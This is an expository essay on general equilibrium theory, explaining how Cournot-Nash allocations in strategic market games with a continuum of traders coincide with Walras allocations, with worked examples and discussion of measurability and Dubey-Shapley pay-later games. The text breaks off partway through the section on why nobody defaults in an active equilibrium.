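# Perfect competition from strategic play: continuum economies and the equivalence of Cournot-Nash and Walras allocations

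## What would it mean to explain price-taking instead of assuming it?

In a perfectly competitive market, no buyer or seller has any power over prices. Each trader decides how much to buy and sell at the going prices without considering whether that decision will shift them, which economists call price-taking. In general equilibrium theory, the study of how the markets for all goods balance at once, economists have mostly assumed this behaviour. From the 1970s onward, some economists and game theorists tried to derive it. They wrote down games in which every trader can try to influence prices, and looked for conditions under which the traders still end up with the bundles of goods that price-takers would have chosen. The cleanest results concern markets with a continuum of traders, as many as there are points on a line, where each trader is negligible on their own.

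### Exchange economies and Walras equilibrium

An exchange economy consists of traders who start with holdings of goods, have preferences over bundles of goods, and trade without producing anything. With $l$ goods, a bundle is a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$ of non-negative amounts, and trader $t$ starts with the bundle $w(t)$. A price vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_l)$ lists one price for each good. Only the ratios between prices matter, since doubling every price doesn't change what anyone can afford, so we can set the price of any one good to 1. At prices $p$ the trader's holdings are worth $p \cdot w(t) = p_1 w_1(t) + \dots + p_l w_l(t)$. The trader's budget set contains every bundle $x \ge 0$ that costs no more than this, meaning $p \cdot x \le p \cdot w(t)$.

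An allocation $x$ divides the existing goods among the traders, so the bundles $x(t)$ add up to the same totals as the holdings $w(t)$. A Walras equilibrium is a price vector $p^*$ and an allocation $x^*$ such that each trader's bundle $x^*(t)$ is the best in that trader's budget set at $p^*$. The allocation $x^*$ is called a Walras allocation.

Dickson and Tonin (2018), in *An Introduction to Imperfect Competition via Bilateral Oligopoly*, use an economy small enough to solve by hand. It has a consumption good and a money that traders value for its own sake. Two sellers each start with 3 units of the good and no money, and two buyers each start with 5 units of money and none of the good. A seller who ends up with $x$ units of the good and $y$ of money has utility $\ln(1+x) + y$, and a buyer with the same holdings has utility $3x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + y$. Set the price of money to 1 and write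 $p$ for the price of the good. A buyer who takes $p$ as given buys until one more unit is worth $p$, and so buys $3 - p$ units. A seller who takes $p$ as given keeps $1/p - 1$ units and sells the other $4 - 1/p$. The market clears when $3 - p = 4 - 1/p$, or $p^2 + p - 1 = 0$, and the positive root is $p = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2 \approx 0.618$. Each seller sells about 2.38 units and receives about 1.47 in money.

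### The effect that price-takers ignore

Why would one of only two sellers, who controls half the supply, take the price as given? To work out what she loses by doing so, one needs a rule that turns the traders' actions into a price. The definition of Walras equilibrium contains no such rule, but a strategic market game does. Traders send quantities of goods or money to market, and a fixed formula converts these into prices and trades. In Dickson and Tonin's version, all trade passes through a single trading post. Seller $i$ sends $q_i$ units of the good, buyer $j$ sends $b_j$ units of money, and the price is the total money $B$ divided by the total quantity of the good $Q$, so $p = B/Q$. Seller $i$ then receives $p q_i$ in money, and buyer $j$ receives $b_j/p$ units of the good.

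Suppose three of the four traders send their Walras quantities. If the remaining seller also sends hers, 2.38 units, the price is 0.618 and her utility is about 1.95. If she sends only 1.66 units, the price rises to about 0.73 and her utility to about 2.06. The Walras quantities are therefore not stable once traders recognize that they can affect the price.

The standard notion of stability in a game is Nash equilibrium: a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Where the strategies are quantities sent to market, economists speak of a Cournot-Nash equilibrium, and the resulting division of goods is a Cournot-Nash allocation. In the four-trader game, a seller's best offer satisfies

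$$\frac{1}{4 - q_i} = \frac{B}{Q}\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{Q}\right).$$

The left side is what the last unit is worth to her if she keeps it. The right side is what it brings in if she sells it, which is the price marked down by her own share of the supply. A price-taker would leave out the bracket. The bracket is one half with two equal sellers and 0.999 with a thousand, and it stays below 1 for any finite number. Buyers face the same kind of markdown. Dickson and Tonin solve the conditions together and find a price of about 0.781, with each seller offering 1.44 units and each buyer offering 1.12 in money. Both sides offer less than they would as price-takers, but sellers hold back more than buyers, so the price is higher.

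Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, criticized writers on equilibrium for traditionally assuming perfect competition while using models with finitely many participants, in which an individual's influence cannot be mathematically negligible. Arrow and Hurwicz, in *Foundations of price dynamics* (online edition 2011), point out a related problem. The usual theory of the competitive economy explains how people rationally choose quantities but not how anyone chooses prices, since everyone takes them as given. A market game solves this problem with a formula that determines prices from whatever the traders send. *Money as Minimal Complexity* (2015) describes this as a basic difference between the two approaches that remains even where they agree on the equilibria, because the Walrasian model doesn't specify what happens when the economy is out of equilibrium.

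### Behaviour that emerges from a trader's place

An economist could also deal with the problem by deciding who has market power. In the Cournot-Walras approach, which several economists developed from the 1970s on, sellers choose quantities strategically while buyers take prices as given. For the same four traders, this approach gives a third price, about 1.29.

| Who takes prices as given | Price | Units sold per seller | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility |
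|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (Walras) | 0.618 | 2.38 | 1.95 | 7.84 |
| No one (Cournot-Nash) | 0.781 | 1.44 | 2.06 | 7.16 |
| Buyers only (Cournot-Walras) | 1.291 | 1.71 | 3.04 | 6.46 |

Holdings and tastes are identical in all three rows. There are as many sellers as buyers, and nothing about the two buyers explains why they should be passive in the last row. Dickson and Tonin call the case odd for just this reason. (Passivity does not account for the whole jump from 0.781 to 1.291. Sellers in the Cournot-Walras model also move first and foresee how the buyers will respond. When Dickson and Tonin keep all moves simultaneous and multiply the buyers without limit, shrinking each one's weight, the price tends to 1.)

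Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts (1980), in *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets*, objected that earlier treatments of markets with both powerful and powerless agents assumed that some agents were price-takers and others strategic, without giving a formal reason why a particular agent should belong to either group. They wanted a model in which "either perfectly or imperfectly competitive behavior may emerge endogenously" (quoted in Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal (2008), *Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*), depending on the agent's characteristics and place in the economy.

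This demand requires every trader to face the same rules and the same notion of equilibrium, so that the modeller cannot make some traders passive by giving them fewer options. Any difference in conduct must then follow from holdings, tastes and size relative to the market. If some traders act as though prices were fixed, that is a theorem about their best replies. The modeller still has to choose how big each trader is and which formula sets prices, but these assumptions concern how the market is built rather than how people behave, and they can at least be compared with actual markets. Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts met their own demand only in a narrow setting. As Busetto and colleagues point out, the model has two goods, and no trader can both buy and sell the same one.

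### Measuring a crowd

To prove anything about traders of negligible size, economists need an exact definition of "negligible", which they take from measure theory, the mathematics of length, area and volume. A measure space of traders is a triple $(T, \mathcal{T}, \mu)$, where $T$ is the set of traders, $\mathcal{T}$ is the collection of groups of traders that have a well-defined size, and $\mu$ assigns each such group $S$ its size $\mu(S) \ge 0$. The size of a union of non-overlapping groups is the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of groups. In the four-trader economy, $\mu(S)$ is the number of traders in $S$.

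A null set is a group $S$ of size zero, $\mu(S) = 0$, though it need not be empty. If $T$ is the interval $[0,1]$ and $\mu$ is length, any finite group of traders is a null set, including a single trader. Theorems about such economies therefore hold for "almost every" trader, meaning all traders except possibly a null set.

An atom is a group $A$ with $\mu(A) > 0$ that cannot be split into two parts of positive size: for every measurable part $B$ of $A$, either $\mu(B) = 0$ or $\mu(A \setminus B) = 0$. In economics, the important case is a single trader with $\mu(\{t\}) > 0$, who represents a large firm or a dominant owner of some good. A space without atoms is atomless, and the usual example is the interval with length as its measure. Aumann remarked that any atomless space would work as well, since the absence of atoms is what leaves each individual without influence. An infinite sequence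 of traders, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, cannot be atomless. If each trader had size zero, the addition rule would give the whole economy size zero, so at least one must be an atom.

With a continuum of traders, integrals take the place of sums. The economy's total holdings are $\int_T w(t)\,d\mu$, and where $\mu(T) = 1$ this is also the average holding per trader. An allocation is an assignment of bundles with

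$$\int_T x(t)\,d\mu = \int_T w(t)\,d\mu.$$

Dickson and Tonin's economy can be spread over the interval $[0, 1]$, with traders in $[0, \tfrac{1}{2})$ as sellers holding 3 units of the good each and those in $[\tfrac{1}{2}, 1]$ as buyers holding 5 units of money each. Total holdings are then 1.5 units of the good and 2.5 of money. The market clears when $\tfrac{1}{2}(3-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 1/p)$, so the Walras price is 0.618 as before. A single seller's "3 units" is now a density, like a wire's three grams per centimetre, which gives no mass to a single point. Aumann advised thinking of an individual's bundle as infinitesimal, with only the pooled bundles of a group of positive size adding up to a real quantity. His main reason for choosing a continuum was that changing the integrand at one point does not change the integral.

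The same notation covers markets that contain giants. Busetto and colleagues take $T_0 = [0,1]$ as the small traders and $T_1 = \{2, \dots, m+1\}$ as $m$ large ones, each of size 1. The total of any quantity $g$ over this mixed economy is

$$\int_T g(t)\,d\mu = \int_{T_0} g(t)\,d\mu + \sum_{t=2}^{m+1} g(t),$$

an integral over the small traders plus an ordinary sum over the large. Part of what Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts meant by a trader's place in the economy is now simply whether $\mu(\{t\})$ is zero.

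Real markets have finitely many traders. Aumann defended the continuum as an approximation to a large finite number of them, just as physicists treat a fluid as continuous although it is made of molecules. He also said that the continuum fails when individual merchants are far from anonymous, as with General Motors, and that a mixed model then suits the market better. The claim that the continuum approximates a large finite market is a claim about finite markets, so it needs its own proof.

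### From Cournot to Codognato and Ghosal

The intuition is much older than this mathematics. Cournot (1838), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles*, let producer $k$ choose an output $D_k$ to maximise profit and arrived at the condition

$$D_k + \left[p - \varphi_k'(D_k)\right]\frac{dD}{dp} = 0,$$

where $D$ is total sales at price $p$ and $\varphi_k'$ is the cost of one more unit. The steeper the producer's own output relative to the response of demand, the further the price stands above that cost. Under what he called unlimited competition, each $D_k$ is so small that its removal would not appreciably change the price. Cournot dropped the term, and what remains is $p = \varphi_k'(D_k)$, the price-taker's rule. So he did derive price-taking from strategic choice, but as an approximation, and for producers only. His buyers are a demand curve.

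Aumann's 1964 paper replaced Cournot's "very small" with "of measure zero". *Large Economies with Social Types* (2026) still describes the continuum as a canonical formulation of perfect competition. Aumann's theorem states that in an atomless economy, the Walras allocations are exactly those that no coalition can improve on by trading among its own members. However, the theorem includes neither individual strategies nor a rule for setting prices.

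In 1973, Martin Shubik objected that Cournot's market is open, with goods flowing out of the model and money flowing in from nowhere, and he argued for closed models that conserve both. In *Noncooperative General Exchange* (1974), Shapley described such a model, a game in which players use one good as money to bid for the others. The price of each good is the total bid for it divided by its total supply. Shapley stated two theorems without proof, one on how the game's Nash equilibria relate to competitive equilibrium when there are many traders. He and Shubik followed with a joint paper in 1977.

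That same year Dubey and Shapley (1977), in *Noncooperative Exchange With a Continuum of Traders*, brought the two lines together by having Aumann's continuum of traders play games of this type. Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts's paper also first circulated that year, in October. Dubey and Shapley's paper did not appear in a journal until 1994, as *Noncooperative general exchange with a continuum of traders*. Its two models differ in what the traders use as money. Codognato and Ghosal (2000), in *Cournot-Nash equilibria in limit exchange economies with complete markets and consistent prices*, used another of Shapley's games, in which traders may offer any good for any other. Like Dubey and Shapley, they claim that in an atomless exchange economy, under conditions that vary with the game, the Cournot-Nash equilibrium allocations coincide with the Walras allocations.

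## Why can one trader in a continuum not move the price?

The equivalence theorems rest on a short argument about integrals. In a market game each trader $t$ sends an action $a(t)$ to market, a list of the amounts of goods or money that she offers. The argument that she cannot affect prices has three premises:

1. Each trader has measure zero, so $\mu(\{t\}) = 0$.
2. Prices depend on actions only through the totals $A = \int_T a(t)\,d\mu$. Some formula $f$ turns these totals into prices, $p = f(A)$.
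3. The formula yields a price at the totals that actually prevail.

Suppose trader $s$ switches from $a(s)$ to some other action $a'$ while everyone else stays put. The totals change by

$$\bigl(a' - a(s)\bigr)\,\mu(\{s\}) = 0.$$

The formula therefore uses the same totals and gives the same price, even if she offers everything she owns or withdraws from the market.

The same calculation applies to any group of size zero, even a cartel of a million traders. Groups of positive size can move the price. If all sellers offer the same amount and a tenth of them withdraw, supply falls by a tenth, and a price equal to total money divided by total supply rises by about 11 percent. This power plays no role in Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no trader can gain by deviating alone.

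The argument fails if any of its premises is dropped. A trader with $\mu(\{s\}) = 1$ changes the totals by the full amount of her switch. In an auction where the highest bid sets the price, a buyer of measure zero can raise the price by outbidding everyone else, since the highest bid is not a function of the total. A single trader can also move the price if others observe her action and respond to her in particular, as they might in repeated play. If nobody offers a good, the ratio of money to supply is undefined, and it stays undefined if one seller makes an offer, because total supply is still zero. The game's designer must specify separately what happens in that case.

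### Weight, influence and conduct

A trader's weight is set by the measure space, but whether the trader can move prices also depends on the price rule. The bidder in the auction has no weight but can raise the price. If a government fixes the price of bread, even a baker with half the supply can't change it.

A price-taker picks the best bundle in her whole budget set at the going prices. A trader who cannot move prices will do this only if the rules of the game let her reach that bundle. Suppose the price is 1 and a seller with one unit of a good would like to sell half of it, but the market accepts at most 0.3 units from each trader. She will sell 0.3 and end up with a different bundle from the one a price-taker would choose, even though she has no influence on the price. A less artificial example is a rule that traders must pay in advance, since someone whose wealth is all in unsold goods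 may then be unable to buy what she can afford.

A textbook price-taker also sees the price before choosing, whereas a trader in a market game makes her offer before the price exists. Nash equilibrium assumes that she correctly anticipates what the others will do. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, call this a metaphysical assumption, but they give two reasons why it is less demanding in a large anonymous game. Players need to guess only how actions are distributed across the population, and when similar situations recur daily, as with commuters choosing a bridge, they can learn this from experience. A trader at a trading post needs to guess even less, because only the ratio of the two totals matters to her. She can still guess wrong, and in Dickson and Tonin's market a price-taking seller who expects a price of 0.70 instead of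 0.618 offers 2.57 units instead of 2.38.

### One market worked both ways

A more symmetric market makes it easy to compare finitely many traders with a continuum. There are $n$ sellers, each with one unit of a good and no money, and $n$ buyers, each with one unit of money and none of the good. Everyone has utility $\ln x + \ln y$ from $x$ units of the good and $y$ of money. As in the four-trader market, they trade at a single trading post and the price is $p = B/Q$, where $B$ is the total money bid and $Q$ is the total supply of the good.

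If seller $i$ offers $q_i$, she keeps $1 - q_i$ units of the good and receives $Bq_i/Q$ in money. Her utility is

$$\ln(1 - q_i) + \ln B + \ln q_i - \ln Q,$$

where $Q$ includes her own offer. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{1 - q_i} = \frac{1}{q_i}\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{Q}\right).$$

The bracket is the same markdown that appeared in Dickson and Tonin's market: one minus her share of supply. For any given $Q$ only one value of $q_i$ satisfies the condition, so in an equilibrium with trade all sellers offer the same amount and each has a share of $1/n$. Writing $q$ for the common offer,

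$$\frac{1}{1-q} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{n-1}{2n-1}.$$

With two sellers the offer is $1/3$, and with ten it is $9/19$, or about 0.474. The buyers' problem is symmetric, so they offer the same amounts of money.

To see how much influence a seller has, hold all other offers fixed and ask by what percentage the price changes when she offers one percent more. This is the elasticity of the price with respect to her offer:

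$$\frac{dp}{dq_i}\cdot\frac{q_i}{p} = -\frac{q_i}{Q} = -\frac{1}{n}.$$

When one seller raises output by one percent, the price falls by about half a percent if there are two sellers and by a tenth of a percent if there are ten.

Now replace the sellers by an interval of length 1 and the buyers by another, so that $Q$ and $B$ are integrals. A seller's offer no longer changes $Q$. At any positive price $p$ she maximises $\ln(1-q) + \ln(pq)$, which gives

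$$\frac{1}{1-q} = \frac{1}{q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A Walrasian seller also sells half her unit of the good. The unit is worth $p$, and with this utility function she divides her wealth equally between the good and money. A buyer likewise spends half a unit of money. Total demand for the good equals total supply when $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2p} = 1$, which gives $p = 1$. Almost every trader ends up with half a unit of each in both the game and the Walras equilibrium.

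| Traders on each side | Elasticity of price to one seller's offer | Each seller's offer | Seller's final good and money | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| 10 | −1/10 | 9/19 | 10/19 and 9/19 | 1 |
| Continuum | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

The price is 1 in every row because both sides hold back in equal proportion, and their effects on the price cancel. Their market power reduces only the amount they trade. We therefore can't conclude from the Walras price alone that traders are acting as price-takers.

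The incentive to sell less is easier to see if all traders begin at the Walras offers of $1/2$. With two sellers, one of them does best by cutting her offer to about 0.366, which raises the price to 1.155 and her utility from −1.386 to −1.317. A seller in the continuum who makes the same cut still faces a price of 1. She keeps more of the good but receives only 0.366 in money, and her utility falls to −1.461.

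Unusually, the continuum seller in this market offers half a unit whatever price she expects, so a wrong forecast does no harm. Dickson and Tonin warn that Cobb-Douglas utilities, the family that includes $\ln x + \ln y$, have features that do not hold in general. The derivation of the markdown and its disappearance in the continuum do not depend on these features, but the simple formula for $q$ does.

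### Offers that have no total

The calculation for the continuum assumed that the offers have a total, which they do when every seller offers half a unit. But a game should assign payoffs to every combination of choices the players could make, and with a continuum of players some combinations have no integral and therefore no total.

The integral of $q(t)$ exists only if the function is measurable, which means that for every number $c$, the group of traders who offer more than $c$ must have a well-defined length. Not every group does. Take the sellers in $[0,1)$ and put two of them in the same family if their labels differ by a rational number. Pick one seller from each family and call this group $V$. Shift $V$ along the interval by every rational number in $[0,1)$, wrapping around at the end, and the shifted copies cover the interval exactly once. These copies form an infinite sequence,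 and if $V$ had a length, they would all share it. Their lengths would then add up to zero if that length were zero and to infinity if it were positive, but the interval has length 1, so $V$ has no well-defined length. If the sellers in $V$ each offer half a unit and the rest each offer a quarter, every seller has made a permissible choice, but total supply is undefined, and so are the price and every trader's payoff.

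Game theorists met this difficulty as soon as they began to study games with a continuum of players. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players with a nonatomic measure. Each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on the distribution of all players' choices, and the standard example is drivers choosing a route into a city. Schmeidler restricted attention to measurable profiles and proved that if payoffs depend on others only through integrals of their choices, there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Payoffs in market games also depend on others through integrals, but his theorem doesn't apply directly, because he gave each player a finite list of actions while a trader can offer any amount up to her holdings, and because the price ratio is undefined when supply is zero.

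In the early 1970s Shapley pointed out to Schmeidler that the unit interval has, in a mathematical sense, more non-measurable subsets than measurable ones, so the payoffs of such a game may be undefined away from equilibrium. Dubey and Shapley discussed the measurability of strategies in 1977. The final section of their *Noncooperative general exchange with a continuum of traders* presents it as a basic problem for agents who choose independently and proposes a way to resolve it.

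Checking whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium requires payoffs only for that profile and for the profiles that differ from it in one trader's choice. Changing a measurable function at a single point leaves it measurable. Every comparison that a trader makes in equilibrium is therefore well defined, even though the game as a whole is not, and the calculation in the log-utility market remains valid.

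Dubey and Shapley's remaining worry is that measurability conflicts with traders choosing independently. By Lusin's theorem, a measurable function on the interval is continuous once one discards a suitable, arbitrarily small set of points. So if the strategy profile is measurable, traders with neighbouring labels choose similar actions, apart from a small exceptional group. But the labels have no economic meaning, and the traders are supposed to choose without coordinating. Khan and Sun (1997), in *On Loeb measures spaces and their significance for non-cooperative game theory*, likewise object that requiring Lebesgue measurability goes against the non-cooperative element of the situation. Al-Najjar (2008), in *Large Games and the Law of Large Numbers*, goes further and argues that measurability smooths out differences between individuals that have a clear strategic meaning in finite games,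 which leaves strategy profiles in continuum games with an "ambiguous meaning".

Aumann wrote that the measurability assumption in his own model has "technical significance only", because non-measurable sets are pathological and unlikely to turn up in an economic model. This defence works better for his theorem than for a market game. The theorem compares allocations and coalitions, so he can restrict it to measurable ones. In a game, traders make their decisions separately, and nothing guarantees that the resulting profile is measurable.

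For equilibrium profiles, measurability often follows from the traders' own optimisation. All traders face the same price. If their holdings and tastes vary measurably with their labels and each has exactly one best offer, those offers form a measurable profile. In the log-utility market, every seller's best offer is $1/2$, and a constant function is measurable. When traders have several best offers, optimisation may not guarantee measurability. Suppose sellers have utility $x + y$ and the price is 1. Any offer between zero and one unit is then equally good, and the sellers' incentives don't rule out a combination of offers whose total is undefined. A theorem about such a market has to assume that the offers form a measurable profile.

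Randomised strategies make the problem worse. If each seller tosses her own coin to decide between offering a quarter and three quarters of a unit, the average offer in a large finite market will be close to one half. On the interval with length as its measure, the usual construction of independent coin tosses doesn't give a measurable profile, so the average offer is undefined. *Finite State Graphon Games with Applications to Epidemics* meets this problem with a continuum of randomly changing individuals, and mentions a remedy from economics, extending the probability space. Sun and Yu (2015) and their co-authors show that a suitable extension, called a Fubini extension, gives an exact law of large numbers, so the population average of independent choices exists and equals its expected value. Traders in the log-utility market have no reason to randomise, because their utility is strictly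 concave in the offer, so at a fixed price the average of two different offers is better than a gamble between them.

Computing equilibria also requires some regularity in how strategies vary across players. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, represent a profile by a neural network that takes a player as input and returns that player's strategy. They train it on some players and rely on it to generalise to the rest, which would not work if players with neighbouring labels had unrelated strategies.

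### Giving every group a size

The group $V$ had no size because an infinite sequence of equal copies of it filled the interval. The contradiction came from assuming that sizes add up over infinite sequences of groups, a property called countable additivity. If we instead require sizes to add up only over finitely many groups at a time, we can give every group of traders a size, and every combination of offers has a total.

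This also lets an infinite sequence of traders be atomless, which countable additivity had ruled out. Number the traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the size of a group be its long-run share of the population:

$$\lambda(E) = \lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{|E \cap \{1,\dots,k\}|}{k}.$$

The even-numbered traders have size one half, and each individual has size zero. If a group's share does not converge, the group can still be assigned a size in ways that respect finite addition. The argument from the three premises works as before, since one trader's action still cannot change a total. Al-Najjar builds large games on a countable population of this type, where any assignment of actions to players is allowed, and shows that every continuum game has a counterpart there with the same payoffs and equilibria.

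With this freedom, an equilibrium may not exist. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an example, adapted from one by Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun. Traders choose between two actions, and $x$ is the share who choose action 1. Trader $t$ receives $1/t - x$ from action 1 and $x - 1/t$ from action 2, so she prefers action 1 exactly when $x < 1/t$. If $x$ is positive, every trader with a number above $1/x$ prefers action 2. Only finitely many traders remain, and together they have size zero, so $x$ would have to be zero. But if $x = 0$, every trader prefers action 1, so $x$ would have to be one. The example therefore has no equilibrium.

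Finite versions of this game do have equilibria. With 100 traders there is one in which traders 1 to 10 choose action 1, and with 10,000 there is one in which traders 1 to 100 do. The share choosing action 1 falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and tends to zero as the population grows. The infinite game ought to describe this limit, but $x = 0$ is not one of its equilibria.

In the corresponding continuum example, traders have labels $t$ between 0 and 1, length is their measure, and $t$ replaces $1/t$ in the payoffs. The traders who prefer action 1 are then those with labels above $x$, a group of size $1 - x$. At $x = 1/2$ the upper half of the population chooses action 1 and no one wants to switch. As $x$ falls towards zero, the group that prefers action 1 grows gradually until it includes almost everyone. In the sequence of traders, the corresponding group has size zero for every positive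 $x$ but jumps to size one at $x = 0$. Countable additivity rules out such a jump, because if a sequence of growing groups eventually takes in the whole population, their sizes must approach the size of the whole.

Khan, Qiao and colleagues (2020) generalize this point in *Modeling large societies*, arguing that countable additivity is necessary in both game theory and general equilibrium theory. They argue that it is needed for equilibria to exist and for the "idealized limit property", which concerns whether the infinite society properly represents the limit of large finite ones. Their existence result, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report it, is that every game on a given space of players has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the measure on that space is countably additive.

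Approximate equilibria can exist even when exact ones do not. If everyone in the example chooses action 2, trader $t$ could gain $2/t$ by switching. Only the traders numbered below 200 could gain more than 0.01, and together they have size zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria exist in a broad class of these games, provided that small changes in the distribution of actions have uniformly small effects on payoffs. Khan and colleagues caution that without additional assumptions even approximate equilibria may not exist.

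Equivalence theorems do not all require countable additivity, since Aumann's core theorem has a version for finitely additive economies. But an equivalence theorem shows only that two sets of allocations coincide, and Aumann noted that both sets in his own result might be empty. Economists would learn little about competition from an equivalence between empty sets, so the standard continuum seems preferable. Its drawback is that some combinations of choices have no payoffs, but no trader has to consider those combinations when she checks her own best reply.

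Khan and Sun reduce even that drawback by keeping countable additivity and replacing the interval with a Loeb space, a construction in which the number of players is an infinitely large whole number and much of the reasoning for finite populations carries over. Properties of the space other than the absence of atoms can also matter. The economists He, Sun and Sun identify a condition called nowhere equivalence and show that it is necessary for several standard results on equilibrium. Roughly, it requires that one can divide every sizeable group of agents more finely than their characteristics alone allow.

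### Does the integral assume the answer?

A sceptic can accept all of this mathematics and still object that the derivation of price-taking starts with traders whose actions don't affect any total. Aumann quotes a complaint by von Neumann and Morgenstern that the accepted claims about free competition were valuable surmises and "inspiring anticipations of results", but not results. The sceptic can ask whether the continuum has turned the surmise into a result or only written it into the definition of an integral. Aumann himself says that in a continuous market "the notion of perfect competition is built into the model".

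He defends the continuum by pointing out that physicists also learn a great deal from ideal states, such as a gas whose molecules never collide. He concedes that a shopping centre does not look continuous, but a policymaker in Washington works with figures for whole regions and industries, in which an individual merchant is as anonymous as a molecule. The continuum also makes it possible to use mathematical analysis on problems that would be hopeless to solve trader by trader.

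That justifies using the continuum, but it doesn't show that the continuum explains anything. The sceptic is right on the narrow point that, if each trader has measure zero and prices depend only on integrals, the claim that no individual can move a price only restates the assumptions. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that traders in an actual market lack influence.

A result about finite markets might persuade such a person. In the log-utility market the elasticity is $-1/n$, which approaches the continuum's value of zero as $n$ grows. Iijima and Oyama (2025) ask more generally for a formal foundation on which the continuum's predictions emerge as the limit of finite models. The sequence of traders with no equilibrium shows that a plausible infinite model can lack such a foundation.

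Still, these premises differ from assuming price-taking directly, because one can change a trader's size or the price rule and see what happens. If one seller has positive weight, the markdown returns to her best reply, whereas a model that assumes price-taking would have her ignore her effect on the price at any size. If the highest bid sets the price, even traders without weight can affect it.

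The premises also don't determine what traders will do once they cannot move prices. With two goods and one trading post, the remaining step was easy because a seller could obtain any affordable bundle she might want by making some offer. This step may not be easy with many goods, because a trader may hold the wrong good to pay with or be unable to spend income she has not yet earned. The best bundle she can obtain through the market may then be worse than the best one she can afford.

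## How do Dubey and Shapley obtain competitive outcomes in games played with money?

A trader who wants to spend income before she has earned it needs either credit or cash. Dubey and Shapley built a game around each. In the "pay-later" game, traders buy with paper money or IOUs of their own making and must redeem them when trading ends. In the "cash-in-advance" game, one of the goods serves as money, and nobody can bid more of it than she holds. No individual in the continuum can change a price in either game. Pay-later leads to Walras allocations under fairly mild conditions, but cash-in-advance reliably does so only if there is enough money and the right people hold it.

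### One trading post per good

In both games each good other than money has its own trading post, which works like the single post in the earlier examples. Trader $t$ can offer an amount $q_j(t)$ of good $j$, up to her holding $w_j(t)$, and bid an amount $b_j(t)$ of money for it. The price is

$$p_j = \frac{\int_T b_j(t)\,d\mu}{\int_T q_j(t)\,d\mu},$$

and she ends up with $x_j(t) = w_j(t) - q_j(t) + b_j(t)/p_j$ units of the good, plus $p_j q_j(t)$ in money from her sales. Sorin (1996), in *Strategic Market Games with Exchange Rates*, points out that in games of this kind each post determines its price independently of the others. If a trader spends more than she earns, no single post can detect it, and someone has to add up her accounts across all of them. Cash-in-advance avoids this problem because the money accompanies the bid, and so it needs no central clearing house.

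No trade is always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to send something to market. The results below concern active equilibria, in which every post has a positive price.

In *Noncooperative general exchange with a continuum of traders*, Dubey and Shapley distinguish three versions of the rules. Under "buy and sell", a trader may do both at the same post. Under "sell-all", she must offer everything she owns and buy back whatever she wants to keep. Under "buy or sell", she may either buy or sell at each post, but not both.

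At given prices, a trader can reach the same bundles under all three versions, provided she can pay for purchases out of later receipts. If she offers one more unit of good $j$ and also bids $p_j$ more for it, she ends up with the same goods as before, and the extra sale pays for the extra purchase. If she has to pay first, she needs more cash under sell-all.

Dubey and Shubik (1977), in *A Theory of Money and Financial Institutions, Part 36*, compare sell-all to turning a nation's entire wealth into money, and a rule that lets traders hold goods back to turning only its income into money. In one of their examples, one type of trader receives 100 units of a good each period and another type receives 1,000, and at competitive prices neither wants to trade. If traders can hold goods back, they need neither a market nor money. Under sell-all, 1,100 units pass through the market every period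 so that everyone can buy back what she started with.

### Paying later

When trading ends, trader $t$ has an account balance of

$$d(t) = \sum_j \bigl(p_j q_j(t) - b_j(t)\bigr) = p\cdot w(t) - p\cdot x(t).$$

The second equality follows from the formula for $x_j(t)$. It means that her overdraft equals the value of her final bundle minus the value of her holdings, however she divided her bids and offers among the posts.

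A game with borrowing needs a rule for traders who can't repay. Shubik (1971), in *A Theory of Money, Prices, and the Rate of Interest, Part II*, had already shown that one cannot even define such a game without borrowing rules or a bankruptcy law. If default cost nothing, traders would bid without limit and no bid would be a best reply. According to Sorin, Dubey and Shapley make defaulters suffer a loss of utility, while other authors confiscate the defaulter's purchases or all her goods, or cancel the trades altogether. Those harsher rules make a trader's payoff jump as soon as she overdraws. With a penalty proportional to the overdraft, it changes gradually. In Dubey and Shubik's version the payoff is

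$$u_t(x(t)) + \lambda(t)\min[0, d(t)],$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the utility that trader $t$ loses per unit overdrawn. A positive balance is worth nothing, because the paper has no use once trading is over.

With prices fixed, she therefore chooses the bundle $x \ge 0$ that maximises

$$u_t(x) - \lambda(t)\max[0,\; p\cdot x - p\cdot w(t)].$$

A Walrasian trader cannot exceed her budget, while a pay-later trader can but loses utility for every unit she overspends. The two choose the same bundle only if this penalty is large enough that the pay-later trader does not gain by overspending.

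### Why nobody defaults in an active equilibrium

Dubey and Shubik state the main result for unlimited credit and attribute its proof to Theorem 1 of Dubey and Shapley's paper. Every active Nash equilibrium matches a competitive equilibrium in prices and allocation, whatever the penalties are. Conversely, if the economy satisfies a boundedness condition, there are penalties at which every competitive equilibrium matches an active Nash equilibrium.

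It may seem odd that the claim about Nash equilibria holds for any penalties, since mild ones should tempt people to default. But sellers receive all the money that buyers bid, so the traders' balances sum to zero:

$$\int_T d(t)\,d\mu = \sum_j\left(p_j\int_T q_j\,d\mu - \int_T b_j\,d\mu\right) = 0.$$

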